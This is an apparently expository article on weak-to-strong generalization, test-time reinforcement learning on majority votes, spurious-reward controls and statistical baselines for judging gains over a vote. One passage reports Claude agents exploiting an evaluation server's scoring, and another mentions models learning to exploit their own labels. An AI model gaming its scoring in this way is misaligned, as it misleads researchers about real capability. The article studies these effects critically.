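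To do better than its labels, the student has to disagree with some of them. On any set of questions,

student's accuracy − labels' accuracy = P(student right, label wrong) − P(student wrong, label right)

A student that reproduces every label is only as accurate as the vote. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) develops a theory in which the student's gain grows with its disagreement with the teacher. But disagreement helps only if the student is right more often than the labels where the two differ.

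### Errors with and without a pattern

Suppose a panel labels thousands of arithmetic problems and gets 20% of them wrong. If the errors are random, nothing about a problem predicts whether its label is wrong, so a model trained on the labels can reproduce the errors only by memorizing individual problems. The other 80% of the labels follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic, which the model probably knows already. On new problems, it will tend to follow those rules and be right more often than the panel. But if the panel always evaluates expressions like −3² as 9, when the convention gives −9, the errors also follow a rule, and the model learns it.

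Long training weakens this protection because the student starts to memorize individual wrong labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore advises against training for too long.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured the effect in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a reward for each answer it generates and becomes more likely to give answers like those with high rewards. Each update combines the effects of many questions. If 100 wrong labels push the model's weights in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about ten times as strong as one label's, rather than the 100 times it would be if they all pushed in the same direction. Correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that don't.

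Random errors are the simplest case. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and flip each reward with probability ε. The expected reward is then

(1 − ε) · r + ε · (1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · r

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same question, so the constant ε cancels. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large as it would be with none flipped, and it points in the same direction.

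Wilson and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They estimated the cosine between each reward's expected update and the update from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random gave 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). They also flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, which gave 0.29. Flipping about 30% by this rule gave −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly against the one from correct labels.

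Rewards based on a majority vote gave an estimate of 1.00, and the estimates for four other models were just as close to 1. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the whole update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label has little effect if the labels on other questions make right answers more likely.

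### Weak labels and a strong student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied students that are much more capable than their teachers. The researchers trained small models on correct labels, used them to label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. The students consistently outperformed their teachers. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap between that teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged confident predictions. The method did much worse at training reward models for ChatGPT.

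Burns and colleagues argue that the weak labels only have to elicit what the strong model has already learned. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* adds that the teacher and student may have learned different things, which would explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. However, the weak teachers had learned from correct labels, so the experiment isn't fully unsupervised.

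Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate the teacher's errors more easily because they will represent human behavior well. A panel of language models could already pose this problem. Like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, a student trained on a lot of text written by other models may be good at predicting their typical mistakes.

Later results vary widely. In tests with image models, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) finds that the share of the gap recovered shrinks as the teacher falls further behind the student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and a team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days. The 97% is weak evidence for a general method. The models were small, and the agents could submit attempts to an evaluation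 server. Anthropic's technical account reports that the agents exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and the gain did not carry over to a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use no separate teacher. Their model trains on its own majority votes, using the unlabeled questions of the test it will take:

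1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model on 32 of the answers, making those with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, whose votes produce new labels.

Before training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on 46.7% of MATH-500. A vote over 64 samples scored 66.4%, according to Wilson and colleagues, who cite Zuo and colleagues' results. After training, single answers scored 83.4% and the vote scored 85.2%. A single answer from the trained model was therefore much more accurate than the original vote, which had supplied its first training labels.

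Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of single answers rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, but the initial votes were already right on 37% of the 30 questions, a difference of about one question from the final accuracy. On GPQA, the accuracy of single answers fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the AIME result to "lucky hits". Suppose that a wrong answer wins with 10 of 64 votes, the right answer gets 4, and the other 50 are scattered among other wrong answers. Those 50 correctly get a reward of 0. In this way, 92% of the initial rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were. But a rule that gave every answer a 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, because the model was wrong that often, and it would have taught the model nothing. The 14 incorrect rewards in the example also do the most harm, because they reinforce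 the wrong answer and discourage the right one.

Much of the gain on MATH-500 may simply come from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Before training, the model scored only 25.9% on the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% on medium ones, and its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments), with a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% on them with an average of 624 tokens. It could probably already solve many of these problems but reached the limit before finishing. Learning to finish an answer does recover latent knowledge, but a model could learn that from almost any reward that favors complete answers.

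Training on the correct answers to the same test questions produced a similar curve on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the voted labels are good, but one would equally expect it if most of the gain didn't depend on the labels.

Wilson and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one set of problems and tested it on another. Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems on which the initial vote was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 updates, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Almost none of these problems appeared in the training set, so the student must have improved by training on other problems.

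Correct labels still worked better than voted ones. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. Single-answer accuracy rose 23.7 points with voted labels and 26.2 with correct ones. Voted labels gave 90% of the improvement that correct labels gave in single answers, but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote. The student mostly learned to give, on the first try, an answer that would already have won its vote.

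### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the labels matter by training the same models with correct answers, voted answers and several rewards that contain little or no information about correctness. The table shows results on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earns a reward | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (points) | Effect on OLMo2-7B |
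|---|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | +29.1 | Clear gain |
| Matching the vote of 64 samples taken before training | +27.1 | Little or none |
| Matching a voted answer that is known to be wrong | +24.1 | Little or none |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | Little or none |
| Putting any answer in the required box | +13.8 | Little or none |

Coin tosses contain no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain from training on them came from something already in the model or the training procedure. Training on the voted labels gained only 5.7 points more. Without the coin-toss control, one might attribute all 27.1 points to the vote and conclude that it contained nearly as much knowledge as the answer key.

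Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's frequent habit of reasoning in Python code that it cannot run. Before training, 65% of its responses did this, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of code responses to over 90%. Without any training, making the model begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers report a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from showing the untrained model a few worked examples.

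Researchers disagree about how random rewards can have a consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a response's probability, which they argue favors responses that are already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that the model was trained on the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A memorized answer may count as latent knowledge, but it won't help with new questions. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

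Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the outcome depended on which version was trained. With a second set, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. Its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but no one could have identified that run without an answer key.

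The control can also provide evidence for voting. If random rewards don't improve a model but voted labels do, the improvement comes from the labels. Researchers disagree about whether this happens outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues report that their method raised Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues reran it on several models and often found no gain on non-Qwen models. Shao and colleagues' starting score for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was only 36.8%, so the two groups evidently tested it under different conditions. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a related control on Qwen2.5-7B, using rewards that appear in the prompt and don't change the weights. Majority-based feedback worked better than spurious feedback, which still worked better than no feedback.

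The ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a standard control and testing on several model families.

### When the student learns the wrong consensus

For a single question considered in isolation, training a model on its own votes strengthens whichever answer is ahead. *Co-RL* (2026) proves this for questions with one right and one wrong answer. Training raises the model's probability of being right if it starts above ½ and lowers it if it starts below ½. A unanimous vote has no effect because every answer gets the same reward, so none is above average.

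Updates from other questions can lead the model to answer a question correctly despite its wrong label, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, but they can also spread an error. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) simulates a model whose answers to different questions depend on a shared parameter. Even when the first majority was right on 80% of the questions, chance variation in the samples could lead the model to give most questions the same answer. In real training, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), models can improve at first and then collapse as they learn to exploit their own labels. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive updates add up slightly faster than chance would predict, and their runs were too short to rule out such a collapse.

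One proposed remedy, from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to check answers with external tools before counting them as votes, which adds new information about correctness. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts a voted label only when the consensus is strong. This avoids many bad labels but can't detect a wrong answer that most samples share.

### Labels from several models

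In Co-RL, two models label questions for each other, so neither simply reinforces its own preference. The paper's equations imply that, if both models learn at the same rate, they converge on the right answer when their probabilities of giving it average more than ½. A model that is right 40% of the time would learn the right answer from a partner that is right 70% of the time, but with a partner at 55%, both would converge on the wrong answer. On a single question, the pair therefore converges on the answer that a combined vote over many samples from both models would have chosen.

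*EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak models and trains a stronger model on their joint labels. The stronger model did better than one trained on a single weak model's labels. But the combined weak models were about as accurate as a strong model trained on weak labels, so combining the weak models may achieve much of the gain without further training.

Training a student could still correct errors that voting cannot, because a student learns a shared error only if similar errors recur across many questions. If all 15 models misread one oddly worded question, the student may still answer similar questions correctly because the labels for those questions are right. A student would learn an error like the shared bias toward about a million that Fortuna and Bertalanič found.

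The results from self-training may not carry over to panels, because a panel's answers stay fixed while the model trains. Wilson and colleagues tested fixed labels by using the untrained model's votes throughout training. These labels were nearly as accurate as labels from votes retaken during training, but they produced much less of the update that correct labels would give.

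## Measuring the gain over a vote

A method that outscores a majority vote may have recovered knowledge that the vote missed. It may also have followed the best model, made more calls to the models, or benefited from how it was scored. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing the method with several baselines.

| Baseline | What a method shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| One model, or the panel's average member | Several answers are better than one |
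| The best model, chosen without labels | The method does more than follow a model that anyone could have identified |
| The best model, chosen with labels | The panel as a whole can do better than any one member |
| A vote over the same number of calls | The gain doesn't come from extra computing |
| A vote weighted with true accuracies | The gain doesn't come only from knowing how accurate each model is |
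| The best rule learned from labels | The method uses something besides the recorded answers |
| The oracle score | The method produces right answers that no model gave |

A single model is a weak baseline, but a crowd doesn't always beat it by much. Douven mentions critics of research on human crowds who find that simple averages are often only modestly better than a randomly chosen forecaster.

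Without labels, one can choose the model that agrees most often with the majority as the best model. Ai and colleagues call the model chosen with labels a "clairvoyant oracle" and exclude it from their main comparison because a user without labels couldn't identify it. The oracle is still useful in an evaluation, because a combination that is less accurate than its best member has not used all the information in the panel's answers.

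The vote needs a sensible rule for ties. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) counts every tie as a wrong answer, which would make the vote too weak as a baseline. In the four-model simulation by Ai and colleagues, the vote scored about 85% with ties broken at random, and counting ties as wrong would lower that to about 74%. A new method that only added random tie-breaking would then appear to gain almost 11 points.

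The best rule learned from labels finds the labeled questions with the same pattern of answers (which model gave which answer) and picks the answer that was correct most often for that pattern. With enough labels, no other rule that uses only the models' answers to one question can do better on average.

### A worked comparison

Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes/no questions. They all agree on 700 and split two to one on the other 300. A new method keeps every unanimous answer but overturns the majority on 60 of the splits.

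| Questions | Number | Vote right | Method right | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 700 | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Split, and the method keeps the majority answer | 240 | 170 | 170 | 240 |
| Split, and the method overturns it | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 860 | 950 |

The average model scores 81.3%, the vote 84.0%, the method 86.0% and the oracle 95.0%. The method overturned the majority on 60 of the 300 splits and was right on 40 of them. The majority is wrong on 110 of the 300 splits, so overturning 60 at random would have been right about 22 times.

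Gap recovered is the method's gain divided by the gain that a stated ceiling would give. With the oracle as the ceiling, it is

(86.0 − 84.0) / (95.0 − 84.0) ≈ 18%

This ceiling is too high to be a realistic target, because on yes/no questions every split vote contains a right answer whether or not any model knew it. The ratio can also be based on very few questions. Liu's panel recovered 100% of the gap on AIME-2024, but that was only six questions.

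The same gain can look different depending on what it is divided by. The method in the example gains 2.0 points overall, or 6.7 points on the splits alone, and reduces the vote's errors by 12.5%. Likewise, Ai and colleagues present a 1.05-point gain on MMLU as 3.36 points on the questions where the models disagreed, and as 9.83% of the questions the vote got wrong. The 9.83% is a net figure, as is the 12.5% in the example, where the method corrects 40 of the vote's 160 errors (25%) but introduces 20 new ones.

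### Testing the same questions in pairs

The vote and the method give the same answer to 940 questions, so only the other 60 can show which is better. If neither were better, each of the 60 would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test measures how far the actual result, 40 to 20, departs from an even split:

(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 361/60 ≈ 6.0

The 1 is a small correction that makes the test more cautious. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). An unpaired test, which treats 84.0% and 86.0% as scores on two separate sets of questions, would give p ≈ 0.21 and miss the difference.

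The test result depends on the number of overturned answers as well as the gain. If the method had overturned 180 splits, 100 rightly and 80 wrongly, it would still score 86.0%, but the statistic would be only 2.0 and p about 0.16.

A small test also can't establish that two methods are equally good. Schoenegger and colleagues, whose work Douven describes, found the median forecast of 12 language models statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But they used only 31 questions, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

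### When the gain is only weighting

McNemar's test shows that the method beats the vote, but not why. If a weighted vote also reaches 86.0% by overturning the vote's answers to the same 60 questions, the gain comes from weighting.

With only three models, such a weighted vote would have to follow one of them every time. Suppose model 1 disagreed with both of the others on exactly those 60 questions. It is then right on 860 of the 1,000, so following it gives the method's whole gain, and the method has recovered nothing beyond model 1's own answers. If the other two models were outvoted as often as each other, one could even identify model 1 without labels, because it agrees with the majority on 94% of questions and each of the others agrees on 88%.

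A vote weighted with true accuracies would not reveal this, though. Models 2 and 3 would each be right 79.0% of the time. The log-odds formula gives model 1 a weight of 1.82 and each of the others 1.32, so models 2 and 3 together outweigh model 1 and the weighted vote's accuracy stays at 84.0%. The formula assumes that the models err independently. If they did, model 1 would be right only 30% of the time when both others contradict it. It is actually right 67% of the time in those cases because models 2 and 3 share errors.

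So a method can beat the accuracy-weighted vote using only the answers. Comparing the method with the rule learned from labels avoids this problem. Model 1 was right on 40 of the 60 questions where it disagreed with all the other models, so the learned rule would choose model 1's answer on all 60.

Suppose instead that each model was the lone dissenter on 100 splits, that the majority was usually right in each group, and that the method overturned 20 splits in each. A fixed rule that uses only the three answers must treat all 100 splits in a group alike, so it is most accurate when it keeps the majority answer. The learned rule would therefore score 84.0%, and the method's extra two points would have to come from another input, such as the models' confidence or reasoning.

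### How much a learned rule adds in practice

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, compared a rule learned from labels with both kinds of vote. They turned each question from MMLU and the medical benchmark MedMCQA into two true/false statements, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Twelve models judged the medical statements and 13 judged the MMLU ones. They used 80% of the statements to estimate accuracies and patterns, and tested on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

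| | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.9 | 84.9 |
| Five most accurate models, plain vote | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| Five most accurate, accuracy-weighted vote | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| Five most accurate, learned rule | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Five models chosen for joint information, learned rule | 83.7 | 85.8 |
| All models, plain vote | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| All models, accuracy-weighted vote | 81.8 | 83.9 |
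| All models, learned rule | 81.2 | 82.9 |

Labels brought almost no benefit for the five most accurate models. Their five answers can form only 32 patterns, and the rule was learned from about 6,700 labeled medical statements, so it should be close to the best possible use of those answers. Yet it only matches the plain vote. A method that beat the vote by two points with these five models would almost certainly be using something besides their judgments of the statement.

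The learned rule is a poor upper bound for large panels. Twelve models can produce 4,096 answer patterns, which leaves fewer than two labeled statements per pattern on average. The rule then mostly fits noise, and the accuracy-weighted vote, which needs only 12 estimates, does better. A method can therefore beat a badly estimated rule without using a new input.

Choosing the panel of models helped more than choosing the rule for combining their answers. Turkmen and colleagues start with the most informative model, then repeatedly add the one whose answers give the most information about the truth beyond what the chosen models' answers already give. On MedMCQA, the five most accurate models include four from OpenAI, whose errors are strongly correlated. The procedure instead picked two from OpenAI and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families, and gained 0.7 points with the same learned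 rule.

The procedure needs labels. The researchers also never scored the chosen five with a plain vote, which might have done just as well. The gain is small, about 12 of the 1,673 test statements. Each score varied by about 0.8 points between random splits, but much of that variation comes from which statements land in the test set. This affects both panels alike, so a paired test would remove it.

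Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how well an endless panel could do if all its models were equally accurate and equally correlated. Their formula for the share of errors that remains is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Here a is the accuracy, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. The correlation ρ is between the hidden normal variables that determine whether each model errs, and it differs from the ordinary error correlation. With the MedMCQA averages of a = 74.6% and ρ = 0.55, the formula gives an error rate of 18.6%, close to the 18.9% of the actual 12-model vote. The proof also shows that a plain vote is the best rule for such a panel. The best single model beats this limit only because the real models are not equally accurate.

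### A combiner that reads the text

In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a combiner to decide which of three models' responses to trust on questions from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Besides the recorded answers, the combiner used the similarity of the written responses, scores for the quality of the reasoning, the models' confidence, and each model's accuracy on each benchmark. It learned from 800 questions per benchmark with known answers.

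On 200 test questions per benchmark, the combiner averaged 60.3%, compared with 52.2% for a majority vote, 54.6% for five samples from one model, and 55.6% for the best model chosen with labels. These gains are large, but the combiner used about 3,200 labeled questions, while the vote used none. Kallem doesn't report results for an accuracy-weighted vote or a rule learned from the answer patterns, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the text.

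Removing the similarity measures from a simpler version of the combiner lowered its score from 59.1% to 54.0%. Removing confidence and model accuracies instead lowered it to 55.3%, slightly below the best single model. Similarity between responses partly reflects the vote count, and a weighted vote also uses model accuracies, so much of the gain might come from weighting the votes better.

The results also need independent confirmation. Two of Kallem's case studies describe a minority of two models, which is impossible with a panel of three. The paper describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. It also reports a significant gain over the best single model on HellaSwag, where the difference is 2.8 points, or fewer than six of the 200 questions. Even in a one-sided paired test, that gain would be significant only if the combiner and the best model differed in correctness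 on about a dozen questions or fewer, which would be surprisingly few for a combiner that switches between three models.

### Controls

Baselines compare scores on ordinary questions. A control changes the questions or the panel so that mere aggregation has a predictable result.

The method in the worked example passes the same-tally test on the 300 splits. The majority is right on 71% of the splits where the method keeps its answer and on 33% of those where the method overturns it, so the method adds about 0.07 bits of information per split beyond the tally. Plain counting would add none, though a weighted vote could also pass. For panels of language models, this test is still mostly a proposal. Ai and colleagues do something close to it when they report gains on questions where their four models disagreed, but they group three-to-one splits with two-to-two ties.

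**Copies of one model.** If two exact copies of model 2 from the example, which is right 79.0% of the time, join the panel, three of the five votes are always the same and the plain vote falls from 84.0% to 79.0%. The copies contain no new information, so a method that recovers knowledge should give the same answers as before. A good rule learned from labels should too, so passing this test doesn't prove recovery. Parisi and colleagues simulated something similar with their cartel of classifiers, and Liu includes a panel of three Qwen models as a near-copy control. Adding exact copies to a panel of language models is a proposal.

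One way to test for a gain over a vote is to mislead two of three models about a fact and leave the third alone, so that a vote always picks the falsehood. A rule that always sided with the minority would get every such question right, so the test also needs an equal number of questions on which only one model is misled. Every question then splits the models two to one, and the majority is right on half of them. If the models also take turns being misled, each is right half the time overall. Plain votes, weighted votes and rules learned from the answer patterns should then all score about 50%, so a clearly higher score has to come from another input.

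The facts should be real, because a real fact fits with other facts the models have learned. If researchers invented both versions of a fact and taught them in the same way, only the answer key would make one of them true, and no method could identify which one.

This full design is a proposal. In a related experiment, *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) exposed either one or all three members of a group to misinformation and measured the accuracy of their consensus. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning with two options per question, a group of Llama-3.3-70B agents scored 73.2% with one member exposed and 50.8%, about chance, with all three exposed. A prompt that encouraged skepticism raised accuracy with all three exposed to 63.4%. The prompt changed the agents' answers, which reweighting their votes could not do. Neither condition tests whether one informed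 member can prevail over two misled ones.

Researchers can also test the methods on questions nobody can answer, writing the answer key by tossing coins after the models have answered. Every method should then score about 50%. On 1,000 yes/no questions, a score outside 47% to 53% would suggest that the key had leaked into the method or its evaluation. A method that reports confidence should also be less confident on these questions than on ordinary ones, though a vote may not be, because models can share a tendency to give the same answer.

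Wen and colleagues' method passed a version of this control, doing no better than guessing on the poems about the sun. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested often failed another version, because they didn't give political value judgments less extreme scores.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tests whether groups of models move toward the truth or just toward each other. It uses 15 facts, 15 common myths and 15 uncertain statements, and specifies that blind agreement would shift the models' beliefs as much on false claims as on true ones. The study also includes long messages with a neutral tone, because confident messages tend to be longer and an effect of length could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of confidence. The same check for length would suit any combiner that uses the models' reasoning.

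### Choices that inflate a gain

**Choosing hard questions with the answer key.** A test on only the questions that the vote gets wrong favors any method that sometimes departs from the vote, because it leaves out every case where departing does harm. The worked example has 160 such questions. The vote scores 0% on them by definition and the method scores 25%, but coin tosses would score 50%. The "hard" part of MMLU that Ai and colleagues use has a milder form of this problem. Selecting the 300 splits is fair because it requires only the models' answers.

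Choosing a method's direction or stopping point by its test accuracy can inflate that accuracy. Contrast-consistent search sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. If researchers try both directions on the test questions and report the better one, a method with no information will average about 54% on 100 yes/no questions. Canavan and colleagues also choose the direction of a baseline probe with random weights this way, so comparing a method with that baseline is fairer than comparing it with 50%. Choosing the direction with a few labeled questions from outside the test set would avoid the problem. If a method separates the groups with 70% accuracy, 11 labeled questions will identify the right direction 92% of the time.

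Stopping training when measured accuracy peaks has a similar effect. Suppose researchers save 20 versions of a model during training, each with a true accuracy of 84%, and test each on 1,000 questions. If the measurement errors were independent, the best version would score about 86.2% on average. That is 2.2 points above its true accuracy, which is more than the whole gain in the worked example. The effect is smaller when all the versions answer the same questions, but it doesn't vanish. Researchers can avoid it by fixing the stopping rule in advance or using separate questions to choose the version.

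**Unequal numbers of calls.** Kallem's combiner uses one of the models to grade the reasoning in each of the three responses, so it makes at least six calls per question, while the majority vote makes three. A vote over six answers would be a fairer baseline. In Liu's main comparison, the panel method makes 15 calls per question (12 for the candidates and three for the panel), while self-consistency makes 12. This difference probably matters little, because even 32 samples from the same generator scored well below the panel on AIME-2024.

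A comparison should match total computing as well as the number of calls, because one long answer from a large model can take more computing than many short answers from a small one. Extra votes from the same few models may add so little that matching the computing hardly changes the baseline, but the only way to confirm this is to run the larger vote.
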